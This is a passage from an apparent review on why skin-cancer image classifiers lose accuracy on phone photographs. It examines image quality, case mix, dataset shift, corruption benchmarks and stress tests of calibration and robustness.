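Poor images may also show lesions that are harder to diagnose. A doctor may struggle to get a good picture because the lesion sits in the crease of the nose or is too large for the lens, and such a lesion could be difficult to diagnose even in a perfect picture. Oloruntoba and colleagues mention lesions that were off-centre or partly outside the frame, and images that showed several lesions. The dermatologists who judged the Danish cases remotely were also less accurate on poorer images, which could be due to the image quality or to harder lesions. To separate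 the two effects, someone would have to take a good and a bad picture of each lesion and give both to the same network.

In this study, the network trained on images from many cameras did not perform better on images from a new one. Its AUROC on the Danish images overall was 0.759, against 0.831 for the one-device network of the same training size. On a second test set, from Queensland, the two networks were nearly equal, at 0.850 and 0.864. Oloruntoba and colleagues conclude that standardised images make a network more general, but they acknowledge that the quality of the two training collections may explain the result. The collections also came from different clinics and patients.

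Removing poor pictures from the training data has had mixed results. Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues (2025), in *DermAI*, trained a small network to detect blur, bad exposure and compression damage, then used it to filter the phone photographs in PAD-UFES-20. Average accuracy across several classifiers rose from 74.6 to 78.2 percent on PAD-UFES-20 itself when they were trained on the filtered set instead of the full one. It rose from 49.8 to 52.0 percent on new phone photographs from a hospital in northeastern Brazil, but fell from 16.7 to 15.8 percent on Stanford's Diverse Dermatology Images. If the filter also removed poor pictures from the PAD-UFES-20 test images, part of the gain there came from an easier test. The two-point gain on the Brazilian hospital's photographs left most of the errors in place, so poor pictures in the training set were not their main cause.

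### Focus

Software can detect blur fairly well, because blur removes sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. One common measure, the Laplacian, compares each pixel with its neighbours. Along a single row, it adds the values on either side of a pixel and subtracts twice the pixel's own value. The edge of a mole might produce the values 10, 10, 90, 90 in a sharp picture and 10, 10, 37, 63, 90, 90 in a blurred one. At the second pixel, the result is 10 + 90 − 20 = 80 in the sharp picture and 10 + 37 − 20 = 27 in the blurred one. Values near zero across the whole image suggest blur.

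*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) combined several such measures into one blur score for dermoscopic images. Even cautious cut-offs removed most of the images dermatologists had labelled low quality and kept most of the good ones. Classifiers often guessed on the low-quality images. This supports a link between blur and failure, but it has the same weakness as the Danish study, because the blurred and sharp images show different lesions.

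A mole with a naturally soft edge also gives low sharpness values in a focused picture. Alves, Moreira and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Focus Assessment on Dermoscopic Images Acquired with Smartphones*, dealt with this by blurring a copy of each image and comparing the two. Extra blur changes a sharp picture a lot and an already blurred one very little, so the size of the change is a better guide to focus than the original value.

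Alves and colleagues built their focus detector by photographing moles on 14 people with 11 phones and two dermoscopic lenses, aiming for at least one sharp and one blurred image of every mole with each combination of phone and lens. They labelled the images themselves, without a dermatologist. On people not included in the training data, the final detector classified focus correctly for 86.2 percent of the finished pictures and 77.9 percent of the live previews.

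The collection has nearly what a direct test of focus requires: real sharp and blurred pictures of the same mole, taken with the same equipment. The detector detects only whether a picture is in focus. Running a diagnostic classifier on both pictures of each mole would show how much focus alone changes its scores. Measuring the loss in accuracy would also require enough confirmed cancers, which 14 volunteers are unlikely to provide.

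*Beyond Blur* (Engel, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of SCIN, Google's public collection of photographs that people sent in of their own skin conditions. In that analysis, dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses depended more on how much context they had than on how sharp the images were. A classifier given only one tight crop lacks that context, even when the focus is perfect.

### Light and colour

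Uneven light is probably the most common fault in pictures that patients take themselves. *Feasibility study of mobile phone photography as a possible outcome measure* graded each fault separately. Patients with systemic sclerosis, a disease that hardens the skin, photographed sores on their fingers with phones. Of about 330 photographs, 77 percent were sufficiently in focus, but only 17 percent had even lighting and 81 percent had some shadow. The study recruited only 12 patients. Fingers are also curved and cast shadows easily, so photographs of a flat mole on the back might turn out better.

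There is little evidence on whether uneven light leads to wrong diagnoses. Alves and colleagues describe earlier software that rated the unevenness of light in 30 dermoscopic images, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings. So a program can recognise bad light, but this doesn't show whether a classifier gives a melanoma a lower score when it is photographed in bad light. Testing that would require photographing the same lesion under several lamps, with the same phone at the same distance.

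Colour is in a similar position. *HIMSS-SIIM Enterprise Imaging Community White Papers* suggests placing a colour wheel in the frame as a reference for correcting the colours afterwards. The method works because the true colours of the reference are known. Suppose that a white patch comes out as 240 for red, 220 for green and 180 for blue. Equal values would make it neutral, so the software multiplies green by 1.09 and blue by 1.33. A brown spot recorded as 120, 70 and 45 then becomes 120, 76 and 60. (Stored pixel values follow a brightness curve, which real software has to undo first.)

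The correction fails if the patch and the lesion are in different light, for example when the hand holding the phone shades only one of them. It also cannot restore a colour that glare has pushed to the maximum value. The colour wheel is a proposal for keeping better medical records, not the result of an accuracy test. A classifier trained on uncorrected pictures could even do worse on corrected ones.

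### How often patients' pictures are unusable

According to *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology*, a literature review, about 5 to 20 percent of pictures by trained clinicians were of low quality in several studies, compared with about 10 to 40 percent of pictures that patients submitted. *Challenges in Teledermoscopy Diagnostic Outcome Studies*, a review of remote diagnosis from dermoscopic images, describes one study in which 36 percent of the images were poor even though the general practitioners had attended an hour's training.

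The most relevant patients are people who have had melanoma and are watching for another. *Achieving integrated self-directed Cancer aftercare (ASICA) for melanoma* describes a digital programme that prompted such patients to check their skin and send in photographs of anything worrying. Of 188 first photographs, 62.7 percent were blurred and 23.9 percent were well focused. About 41 percent were good enough for a clinical decision. At least eight of the usable photographs must have been blurred, because there were too few others, so a person can sometimes use a blurred photograph.

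Patients did much better in *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis*, where assessors judged 85 percent of 71 photographs good and only 9 percent bad. Those pictures showed eczema, a rash that often covers a wide area, and a phone focuses more easily on a broad patch of skin than on a 4-millimetre mole. The patients had also kept these photographs on their phones, and most had taken them to show a doctor.

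Patients can still take poor images with a dermoscopic lens. In *Perspectives and Experiences of Patient-Led Melanoma Surveillance Using Digital Technologies*, five of six treating clinicians said that patients' images were often not good enough. One recalled a patient whose poor dermoscopic images led to an unnecessary clinic visit.

Part of the wide range in these figures comes from disagreement among graders and how their votes are counted. In Engel's data, three dermatologists voted on whether each of 688 SCIN cases was usable, and they disagreed on 331. All three rejected 45 cases (7 percent), at least two rejected 145 (21 percent), and at least one rejected 376 (55 percent).

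Engel's program for screening out unusable cases reflects the same disagreement. It checks up to three views of each case for the fine lines on the skin's surface, which disappear when focus or light is poor. Its AUROC for separating usable from unusable cases was 0.96 where the dermatologists agreed and 0.81 where they did not. Engel attributes most of the apparent errors to differences of opinion among the doctors, which is plausible, but even a perfectly consistent grader would find borderline pictures harder to judge.

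Accuracy studies usually exclude the worst pictures, so their results apply only to the rest. In *Use of convolutional neural networks in skin lesion analysis*, Wong, Ratliff and colleagues (2022) developed a classifier at Duke University using images from phones and similar devices, some taken through a dermoscopic lens. It reached an AUROC of 0.79, but they had excluded pictures with poor light or very few pixels on the lesion.

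Unreadable pictures can substantially reduce the number of cancers a classifier catches. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of cancers in readable pictures and a fifth of first pictures are unreadable. Of 100 patients with cancer, 80 would send a readable picture the first time. In ASICA, patients sent another photograph in 48 of the 109 cases where the clinic asked for one. At that rate, about 9 of the other 20 patients would send a second picture. Even if all 9 were readable, the classifier would catch 80 percent of 89 cancers, or about 71. The 11 patients who sent no second picture would get no result.

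## Is the loss due to the camera or to different patients and lesions?

Lighting, focus and the phone used can change a classifier's scores. But when accuracy is lower on phone photographs than on a dermoscopic dataset, the patients, the lesions and the doctors who labelled them have usually changed too. *BenchMD* (2023), a set of standard tests for medical AI, uses BCN20000 for training and HAM10000 and PAD-UFES-20 for testing. It lists differences between the datasets in country and period of collection. The diagnoses also vary in detail, so clinicians had to group squamous cell carcinoma with its early forms to get labels that fit all three datasets.

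### The same classifier with a different mix of cancers

Moleanalyzer pro missed 7.5 percent of melanomas and 30.3 percent of rare cancers on the Heidelberg dermoscopic images. At those rates, its overall sensitivity would be 87.9 percent (0.8 × 92.5 + 0.2 × 69.7) in a clinic where 80 percent of the cancers are melanomas and the rest are rare cancers, but 74.3 percent in a clinic where only 20 percent are melanomas. Sensitivity would differ by nearly 14 points even though the program, the camera and the miss rate for each type of cancer are the same in both clinics.

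The mix of lesions can also raise the figure. Moleanalyzer pro missed only 1 of 35 basal cell carcinomas on dermoscopic images, so its figure would be higher in a clinic that sees many of them. The mix does vary this much between real clinics. *Malignancy Prediction and Lesion Identification from Clinical Dermatological Images* (2021) reports that melanoma makes up under 5 percent of all skin cancers, far below its share of the Heidelberg sample.

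To include the effect of the camera, the example can use the miss rates for close-ups of the same lesions, which were 35.8 percent for melanomas and 54.5 percent for rare cancers.

| Overall sensitivity | Melanomas are 80% of cancers | Melanomas are 20% of cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic images | 87.9% | 74.3% |
| Close-up photographs | 60.4% | 49.2% |

Sensitivity falls from 87.9 percent on dermoscopic images from the first clinic to 49.2 percent on photographs from the second, a loss of 38.7 points. The change of image type accounts for 25 to 28 of those points and the change in the mix of patients and lesions for 11 to 14, depending on which change is counted first. Someone who compares two unrelated datasets has only the first and last sensitivity figures and can't separate the two effects.

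The mix of benign lesions affects false alarms in the same way. Skin tone and body site can also matter, and the labels may be less reliable in one dataset than in the other.

### Large losses between dermoscopic datasets

If the camera were the main cause of these losses, classifiers should do well when they move from one dermoscopic dataset to another. In *Domain shifts in dermoscopic skin cancer datasets*, Fogelberg, Chamarthi and colleagues built a collection to test this, using melanomas and naevi from HAM10000, BCN20000 and a set from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK). They grouped the images by source, which they treated as a technical difference, and by patient age and body site, which they treated as biological differences. After they dropped the smallest groups, 11 remained. The reference group was HAM10000 lesions on the trunk, arms and legs of patients over 30.

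They then measured how far each group's images were from the reference group, first by comparing pixel values directly and then by comparing the features that a standard network extracts. They kept melanomas and naevi apart, because melanomas tend to be darker and a group with more of them would look different for that reason alone. The groups from Barcelona and New York were further from the reference group than the other HAM10000 groups, and Barcelona's were the furthest.

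These distances describe the images, not the errors a classifier makes on them. In *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification*, Chamarthi, Maron and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the reference group and tested it on the other ten. They report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas, averaged over all thresholds. Random scoring gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of melanomas in the group, so each result has to be compared with that share.

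| Test group | Differs from the training group in | Lesions | Melanomas | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, head and neck | Body site | 220 | 45% | 0.69 |
| Barcelona, trunk and limbs | Clinic | 4,639 | 41% | 0.57 |
| New York, trunk and limbs | Clinic | 1,847 | 31% | 0.34 |
| HAM10000, palms and soles | Body site | 218 | 7% | 0.37 |
| Barcelona, aged 30 or under | Clinic and age | 879 | 8% | 0.19 |
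| New York, aged 30 or under | Clinic and age | 464 | 8% | 0.15 |

The first two groups have similar shares of melanomas, and the network did better after a change of body site than after a change of clinic. The palms and soles and the younger patients also have similar shares, and the network did better on the palms and soles, although that group has only 15 melanomas and its result varied widely between training runs. On the New York lesions from the trunk and limbs, the network scored 0.34, barely better than the 0.31 expected by chance. Every image in this test was dermoscopic, so a similarly poor result on phone photographs would not show that the phone caused it.

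The cause of the collapse is harder to identify. Fogelberg and colleagues call the difference between clinics technical, and the images from the three sources differ in brightness, contrast, colour and blur. But the files do not record the equipment, and clinics also differ in their patients and in the moles they choose to photograph. Melanomas made up 41 percent of the Barcelona group and 10 percent of the matching HAM10000 group, which suggests the two sources selected their lesions very differently.

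The network did better on Barcelona's images than on New York's, even though Barcelona's were further from the training images. This suggests that unfamiliar-looking images were not the main problem. More likely, the New York melanomas and naevi were harder to tell apart.

### Clinicians' and patients' phone photographs

The best-known attempt to separate these causes in photographs is *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025), from Google and Stanford. It tested a Google model on cases that 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area had sent to Stanford's dermatologists for remote advice. The model ranks 419 skin conditions using up to six photographs and answers to 25 questions about the patient. Google had trained it on 41,290 cases from other sources, mostly photographed by clinicians.

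Clinicians took the phone photographs in 1,681 of the Stanford cases, and patients took them in 569. A panel of three dermatologists set the reference diagnosis from the photographs and a short history. An answer counted as correct if its top three conditions included the panel's first choice. To test the effect of the case mix, Rikhye and colleagues drew 500 cases from each group so that the conditions appeared in the same proportions as in the model's development data.

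| Correct within the top three | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Model, cases as collected | 73.6% | 70.7% |
| Model, cases matched to the development data | 83.6% | 79.1% |
| Stanford dermatologists, cases as collected | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Stanford dermatologists, matched cases | 77.3% | 88.9% |

The model was right on 82.6 percent of new cases from its original sources. Its accuracy was 9 points lower on the clinicians' photographs at Stanford, and matching the conditions recovered the full loss. On the patients' photographs, its accuracy was about 12 points lower, and matching recovered 8 of those points. The preprint, *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024), concludes that the mix of conditions is the main source of errors, rather than demographics or "image capture mode". The published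 version says only that the mix contributes to the loss. Dolphin and Knowles (2026) repeat the stronger claim in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, where they cite the study as identifying condition mix, rather than image quality, as the primary source of error.

The study's own figures give a weaker result when the matching is done in the other direction. The model's accuracy in any group of cases is a weighted average:

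accuracy = Σ share(c) × accuracy(c), with the sum running over all conditions c.

If the two sources differed only in their mix of conditions, resampling the model's original test cases to Stanford's mix should reproduce Stanford's result. The model scored 78.9 percent on the resampled cases, 5 points above its result on clinicians' photographs and 8 points above its result on patients' photographs. When the resampling is done in this direction, the mix explains about 4 of the 9 points lost on clinicians' photographs and 4 of the 12 lost on patients'. The model must therefore have been less accurate at Stanford on at least some of the same kinds of condition.

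The cause could be the photographs, the patients or the way the panel labelled the cases. It could also be differences within a category, since the matching to Stanford's mix used 11 broad groups such as infections and growths. These shares are rough. The published interval for the 82.6 percent runs from 81.9 to 91.6, which is so lopsided that one of the numbers may be a misprint.

The dermatologists were almost 9 points more accurate on the patients' cases than on the clinicians', which suggests that the patients' cases were easier. The model was reported to do equally well on both, so the patients' photographs may have reduced its accuracy. Where all three panel members agreed on the diagnosis, the model was right in 82 percent of the clinicians' 646 cases and 72 percent of the patients' 249, while the dermatologists were above 90 percent on both. The model's 10-point difference is about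 three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

Rikhye and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates how each factor relates to errors while holding the others constant. The skin condition and the ambiguity of the case were associated with the model's errors. The only image quality factor associated with errors was a large area of clothing or background in the frame. The other image quality factors may still have an effect despite missing statistical significance, and the study had already excluded 12 undiagnosable cases, some of them because of poor images.

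Retraining the model gave better support for their view. Adding a random fifth of the Stanford cases to the training data gave the model examples of both Stanford's photographs and its conditions, but accuracy on the remaining clinicians' cases rose only from 72.6 to 74.2 percent. Choosing the added cases to favour conditions that were rare in the original data raised it to 83.7 percent. If unfamiliar photographs had been the main obstacle, the random sample should have helped more. The contrast is weaker for patients' photographs, where the random sample raised accuracy from 69.7 to 77.1 percent and the chosen sample raised it to 80.2 percent.

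*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* also hints that a different mix of diagnoses may contribute to the loss. For its classifier, trained on American remote-consultation cases, a Colombian set with a mix of diagnoses similar to the training data was less challenging than an Australian set of mostly high-risk conditions. But the Colombian images were also remote-consultation photographs, while the Australian ones came from clinics, so the kind of image changed along with the mix.

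The Stanford study therefore supports a claim about how phone photographs compare with other phone photographs, across all kinds of skin disease. Growths were a minority of the cases, and none of the results concern a move from dermoscopic images to photographs. Google funded the study, employed many of its authors, and has an interest in showing that its model works on pictures that patients take.

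### Photographs from an internet forum

*The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* (Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues, 2022) used 1,282 pictures posted to Reddit's melanoma forum to test a newer version of ModelDerm, the classifier trained on close-up photographs. The AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.800, compared with 0.969 on photographs from Korean hospitals and 0.925 on a set from Edinburgh. At a threshold meant to catch 90 percent of cancers, ModelDerm caught 67.5 percent of those in the forum pictures.

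Their results suggest that poor image quality, which they blame for the loss, explains only a small part of it. Their software rated 787 of the forum pictures adequate and the other 495 inadequate. The AUROC was 0.810 on the adequate pictures and 0.784 on the inadequate ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Discarding every inadequate picture would raise the AUROC by only 0.01, while the gap to the hospital sets is at least 0.125.

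Picture quality had a clearer effect on the scores. At the same threshold, ModelDerm flagged 74.1 percent of cancers in adequate pictures and 52.6 percent in inadequate ones, while its specificity was higher in the inadequate pictures, at 82.7 percent compared with 73.1 percent. Moleanalyzer pro showed the same pattern on close-ups. Six general physicians judged all the pictures and named the right condition about equally often in both groups (35.8 and 38.4 percent), so the lesions in the poor pictures were probably no harder to diagnose. However, the physicians were wrong most of the time, so their accuracy is only a rough measure of difficulty.

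The rest of the gap has several possible causes. Pathologists had confirmed the cancers in the hospital sets, whereas a panel of five doctors labelled the forum pictures mostly from the photographs and what the poster wrote. If a label is wrong, a correct answer from the classifier counts as an error. The patients also differed, since the forum's users were mostly young people worried about a mole, while doctors had already selected the hospital patients.

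Han and colleagues also tested ModelDerm on 340 remote-consultation photographs from Chile. Its first choice was right for 46.5 percent, compared with 54.5 percent in the Korean hospitals. They attribute the drop to conditions that the classifier had never learned, which appeared in 35 of the photographs. ModelDerm was bound to get these wrong whatever camera was used. Without them, its accuracy would have been about 52 percent, so the unfamiliar conditions account for roughly two thirds of the difference from Korea.

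### Tests that change everything at once

Phone photographs from two Brazilian hospitals can differ enough to cause a large loss of accuracy. Bezerra and colleagues trained networks on the phone photographs in PAD-UFES-20. These networks lost about 25 points of accuracy on photographs that doctors and students took with the DermAI phone app. On Diverse Dermatology Images, the American collection, the networks did no better than random guessing among the six diagnoses.

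Phones, hospitals, diagnoses and labelling all differ between the two Brazilian sets. In the DermAI set, the attending dermatologist labels each lesion first, and only suspicious lesions are biopsied. The American set also differs in skin tone, by design. The networks' 74.6 percent on PAD-UFES-20 may also have been too high to begin with. That collection has more images than lesions, and Bezerra and colleagues describe a fixed split between training and test images but don't mention splitting by patient, as Zhuo and colleagues did. If some test lesions also appeared in training, part of the apparent loss on new photographs comes from losing that advantage.

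In *Clinical and dermoscopy image-based deep learning models for skin lesion diagnosis*, Oyedeji (2024) trained four network designs on the dermoscopic images of ISIC 2019 and on the smartphone photographs of PAD-UFES-20, then tested them on unfamiliar images of both kinds. The networks trained on photographs generalised better to both. This is surprising because ISIC 2019 has about 11 times as many images, and it counts against the idea that photograph training does not transfer to dermoscopy.

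The two collections differ in much more than the type of image, so the result does not show that photographs are better training material. PAD-UFES-20 has many basal cell carcinomas and few moles, and a network trained on it may do well because the test set has a similar mix. The labels also differ. According to *Federated generative prompt learning with vision foundation models*, those in ISIC 2019 come from biopsies, expert agreement or follow-up. To isolate the effect of image type, Oyedeji would have needed both a dermoscopic image and a photograph of each training lesion.

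Some papers name the whole difference between image sets after the equipment. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* uses "cross-device domain shift" for PAD-UFES-20. The photographs in that set do vary in lighting, resolution, background and distance, but the term can lead readers to attribute any drop in accuracy on the set to the change of device.

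The same mistake can happen when the research question is about patients. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) asked whether unfamiliar diseases or darker skin cause more errors. A network trained on dermoscopic images of growths had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on images like those it was trained on and 0.21 on the patients' photographs in SCIN, where chance across the seven categories is 0.14. The gap between skin tone groups in Diverse Dermatology Images was 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the network. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease matters more than skin tone.

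The first comparison, however, also moves from dermoscopic images to patients' photographs, so the fall from 0.62 to 0.21 combines the effects of new diseases and a new kind of image. A general network with no special training on skin fell by only 0.16, against 0.41 for the dermoscopy-trained one. The extra loss could come from specialising in cancers or in dermoscopic images, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The skin tone figure is also uncertain, because it is the gap between the best and worst of three groups with 55 to 77 test images each, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.1 between groups that small.

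### What pairing, matching and reweighting can settle

Paired images of the same lesion remove most of these doubts, because only the way of taking the picture changes. They still provide little evidence about phones that weren't tested, or about harmless spots that no clinic would photograph twice.

The Stanford study had 79 cases with photographs from both a clinician and the patient, but Rikhye and colleagues excluded them because they did not fit either group and were too few to analyse reliably. If the two photographs had led to different results in about a third of these cases, as happened with Moleanalyzer pro, comparing them could have detected only a difference of about 15 points or more. The comparison would still have been the study's only direct evidence on whether results depend on who takes the photograph.

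Matching by diagnosis means choosing cases so that each diagnosis has the same share in both datasets. This removes the effect in the worked example, where melanomas went from 80 to 20 percent of cancers. The melanomas in the two datasets can still differ, and thin early melanomas are harder to classify than thick ones. Matching also discards cases, and PAD-UFES-20 has only 52 melanomas to begin with. A sensitivity of 80 percent measured on 52 lesions has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

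Reweighting keeps every case but counts some more than others. Each case's weight is the share of its diagnosis in the target dataset divided by its share in the dataset at hand. To give PAD-UFES-20 the mix of HAM10000, each melanoma would count 4.9 times, each naevus 6.3 times and each basal cell carcinoma 0.14 times. A few mislabelled melanomas could then shift the result a lot, and reweighting cannot make up for a diagnosis that is missing from one of the datasets. Like matching, it assumes that lesions with the same diagnosis are equally hard to classify in both datasets. Reweighting in both directions is an easy check on that assumption, and the Stanford figures failed it.

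Pairing and reweighting work best together, because a paired study measures the loss for each diagnosis and a clinic can then weight those losses by its own mix of cancers. In the Heidelberg pairs, sensitivity fell by 28 points for melanoma and 34 points for basal cell carcinoma. A clinic where nine cancers in ten are basal cell carcinomas and the rest are melanomas should therefore expect to lose about 34 points of sensitivity when it switches to close-ups. That estimate is based largely on 35 basal cell carcinomas, so it could be wrong by 15 points or more.

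## Do artificial blur and colour changes predict failures on real photographs?

Paired photographs take years to collect, so many researchers alter images they already have. A program can blur a thousand dermoscopic images in seconds. The lesions and diagnoses stay the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from the alteration and not from differences between patients. It is less clear whether a classifier that fails on artificially blurred images also fails on photographs people take with their phones.

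### How a corruption test works

A synthetic corruption is an artificial change to a stored image, such as added blur, noise or a colour cast. A corruption test applies several of these changes to labelled test images at fixed strengths, runs a trained classifier on the originals and the altered copies, and measures how much the classifier's accuracy drops. Every classifier receives the same altered copies, so the test can also rank classifiers.

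*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, a collection of everyday pictures with artificial corruptions. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) adapted this approach to 12 collections of medical images, one of them dermoscopic. They apply each corruption at five severities. In their example, the brightness factor rises from 1.1 at the lowest severity to 1.9 at the highest.

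Their measure is the balanced error, which is 1 minus the share of each diagnosis that the network gets right, averaged over the diagnoses. They add up a network's errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an old network that serves as a yardstick:

corruption error = Σ error / Σ error of AlexNet

A second measure first subtracts each network's error on the original images, so it counts only the loss:

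relative corruption error = Σ (error − original error) / Σ (AlexNet's error − AlexNet's original error)

The two measures can disagree, as these invented figures for a single corruption show.

| Balanced error | Originals | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 24% | 26% | 30% | 38% | 47% | 59% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
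| Network P | 20% | 22% | 25% | 30% | 38% | 45% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Network Q | 12% | 16% | 22% | 30% | 40% | 52% | 0.80 | 1.25 |

Classifiers P and Q have the same corruption error, but Q performs better on clean images and its performance drops more on corrupted ones. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing how bad a clinic's images are. Q would be the better choice if most are sharp, and P if most are bad.

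### Corruption tests for skin images

In 2021, Maron, Schlager and colleagues released three sets of dermoscopic images with their paper *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*. Skin Archive Munich (SAM) holds 319 unaltered images of 194 melanomas and 125 naevi, all with a biopsy result. SAM-C contains copies altered to imitate low-quality images, and SAM-P contains slightly changed copies for testing whether a classifier's answer stays stable. Maron and colleagues keep the diagnoses private and score other teams' predictions, which stops developers from tuning a network to the test.

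All four network designs tested on the benchmark were susceptible to both kinds of change. With 125 naevi, a specificity of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the benchmark can detect large differences between networks but not small ones. It also contains no ordinary photographs, so it measures how well a classifier performs on poor dermoscopic images, and any conclusion about phone photographs is an extrapolation.

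Di Salvo and colleagues built on this work to choose corruptions for DermaMNIST, a set of dermoscopic images from HAM10000 with seven diagnoses. They added four kinds of noise and three kinds of blur (poor focus, movement and zoom), raised and lowered brightness and contrast, and compressed and pixelated the images. They also added black corners, like those left by the round opening of a dermatoscope, and the kind of text that cameras print on images. They did not include colour cast, uneven light or glare, which are three of the most obvious ways in which a phone photograph differs from a dermoscopic image.

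Their comparison of five networks gives balanced accuracy averaged over all 12 medical collections, which range from chest X-rays to microscope slides.

| Network | Original images | Altered images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 |
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 |

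ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. It ranked third on the original images and first on the altered ones, while DenseNet121 dropped from second to fourth. On everyday pictures, by contrast, networks with similar accuracy on the originals also had similar corruption errors. The rankings of ViT-B/16 and DenseNet121 cover 12 image collections, only one of them of skin, so the order for skin lesions alone could be different.

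A second experiment by Di Salvo and colleagues gives a result for skin images alone. They trained an 18-layer network on DermaMNIST, and it reached an AUROC of 0.781 on altered test images. Adding the same kinds of corruption to the training images raised the AUROC by 0.163. The gain was only 0.068 when they left out the whole family of corruptions used in the test, for example by training without any blur and testing on blur. More than half of the benefit depended on training with the kind of corruption used in the test. If robustness carries over only partly from artificial noise to artificial blur, it may carry over even less to real photographs, which differ in more ways.

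Blur and colour changes may also harm performance to different degrees. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) tested networks on microscope images of bowel tissue. Movement blur harmed performance most. Poor focus and brightness changes also harmed it substantially, while changes in staining, colour saturation and pixel size had much less effect. This order may not hold for skin, where shades of brown, blue and grey are evidence for a diagnosis.

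Tests on artificially corrupted skin images go back at least to Mishra (2020), who added motion blur and shot noise, the grain that appears in dim light, to images of ten skin conditions such as acne and blisters. More recent studies mostly use such tests to check one new model rather than to compare existing ones. For example, *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) tests a HAM10000 classifier under "common image corruptions and acquisition perturbations" and also checks its accuracy and calibration.

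*CAMEO* (2026) describes a more specific stress test, which keeps the lesion from a dermoscopic image but repaints the skin around it in a different tone. In one example, an ordinary network's melanoma probability for the same lesion varies widely with the tone of the surrounding skin. A network trained on repainted images to prevent this scored 0.810 on the repainted test images, compared with 0.792 for networks trained on changes to the colour and brightness of the lesion alone. The paper concludes that editing the lesion is no substitute for editing the background, but the 1.8-point gap is weak support for this, because the paper counts results within 2 points as a match on the original images. The variation in melanoma probability is more informative, because a phone's white balance and a patient's tan also change how the skin around a mole looks.

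### The stress tests in San Francisco

Few studies have tested the same classifiers on both artificially changed images and real repeat photographs. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) did so in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, using classifiers that distinguish melanomas from naevi. All the classifiers had the same 50-layer network design and were pretrained on ImageNet. They differed only in the images used for further training.

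| Model | Training images |
|---|---|
| A | All images, dermoscopic and ordinary |
| B | Dermoscopic images only |
| C | Ordinary photographs only |
| D | Ordinary photographs from one Veterans Affairs skin clinic only |

For each model, Young and colleagues trained five networks on different parts of the data and averaged their scores. The images came from ISIC, the San Francisco Veterans Affairs clinic and two other image libraries. The models were about as good as dermatologists at ranking lesions, and the differences in AUROC between them were not statistically significant. Young and colleagues mainly describe Model A and report similar results for the others.

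Young and colleagues used seven test sets, five of them from settings that had supplied no training images. Three sets contain only images selected for quality. These are a dermoscopic set from Hospital Pedro Hispano in Portugal and the two halves of the German benchmark, with 100 dermoscopic images and 100 close-ups. The other four came from the Veterans Affairs hospital and the University of California, San Francisco, and were not selected this way. The set most relevant to phone use contains 101 lesions that doctors had referred for remote diagnosis. Fourteen American dermatologists also judged these lesions, which gave the researchers a realistic decision threshold. Model A classified a lesion as suspicious when its predicted probability of melanoma exceeded 20.9 percent, the threshold at which the model was as sensitive as the dermatologists.

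The first stress test was calibration. Young and colleagues adjusted the models' confidence by temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax. If the raw score for melanoma is 4 higher than for naevus, the softmax gives melanoma a probability of 98 percent. With a temperature of 2, the difference shrinks to 2 and the probability to 88 percent. The order of the lesions stays the same. The right temperature makes a model's confidence match its accuracy on images held back from training.

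This correction did not carry over to new images. All the models were less well calibrated on every test set than on the images used to choose the temperature, even when both came from the same source. On the remote-diagnosis set, Model A's confidence implied that 90.7 percent of its answers would be right, but only 78 of 101 (77.2 percent) were. It was better calibrated on the 100 German close-ups, although neither set was used to choose the temperature. Young and colleagues suggest that networks may be better calibrated on carefully selected images.

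The second test used types of lesion that the models had not been trained on. Young and colleagues gave Model A, which was trained only on melanomas and naevi, 132 actinic keratoses and 1,518 seborrhoeic keratoses. Its confidence on these was about the same as on real melanomas. The team also trained versions that could decline to answer uncertain cases, but these were no better at identifying which cases to decline. Blurring the images would not have revealed this weakness, because it comes from the lesion's diagnosis rather than the quality of the picture.

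For the third test, Young and colleagues rotated the test images, flipped them left to right, and changed their brightness and contrast. The median change in melanoma probability was only 1.4 percentage points, but some lesions lay close to the threshold and others changed much more. Depending on the test set, the networks classified between 6.5 and 22 percent of lesions correctly in at least one version and incorrectly in another. Training had included these same kinds of changes, but they explain that an image can be rotated by any angle, so training can cover only some of the possible versions. Averaging the scores over many altered copies of each test image did not raise the AUROC.

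### Altered copies compared with repeat photographs

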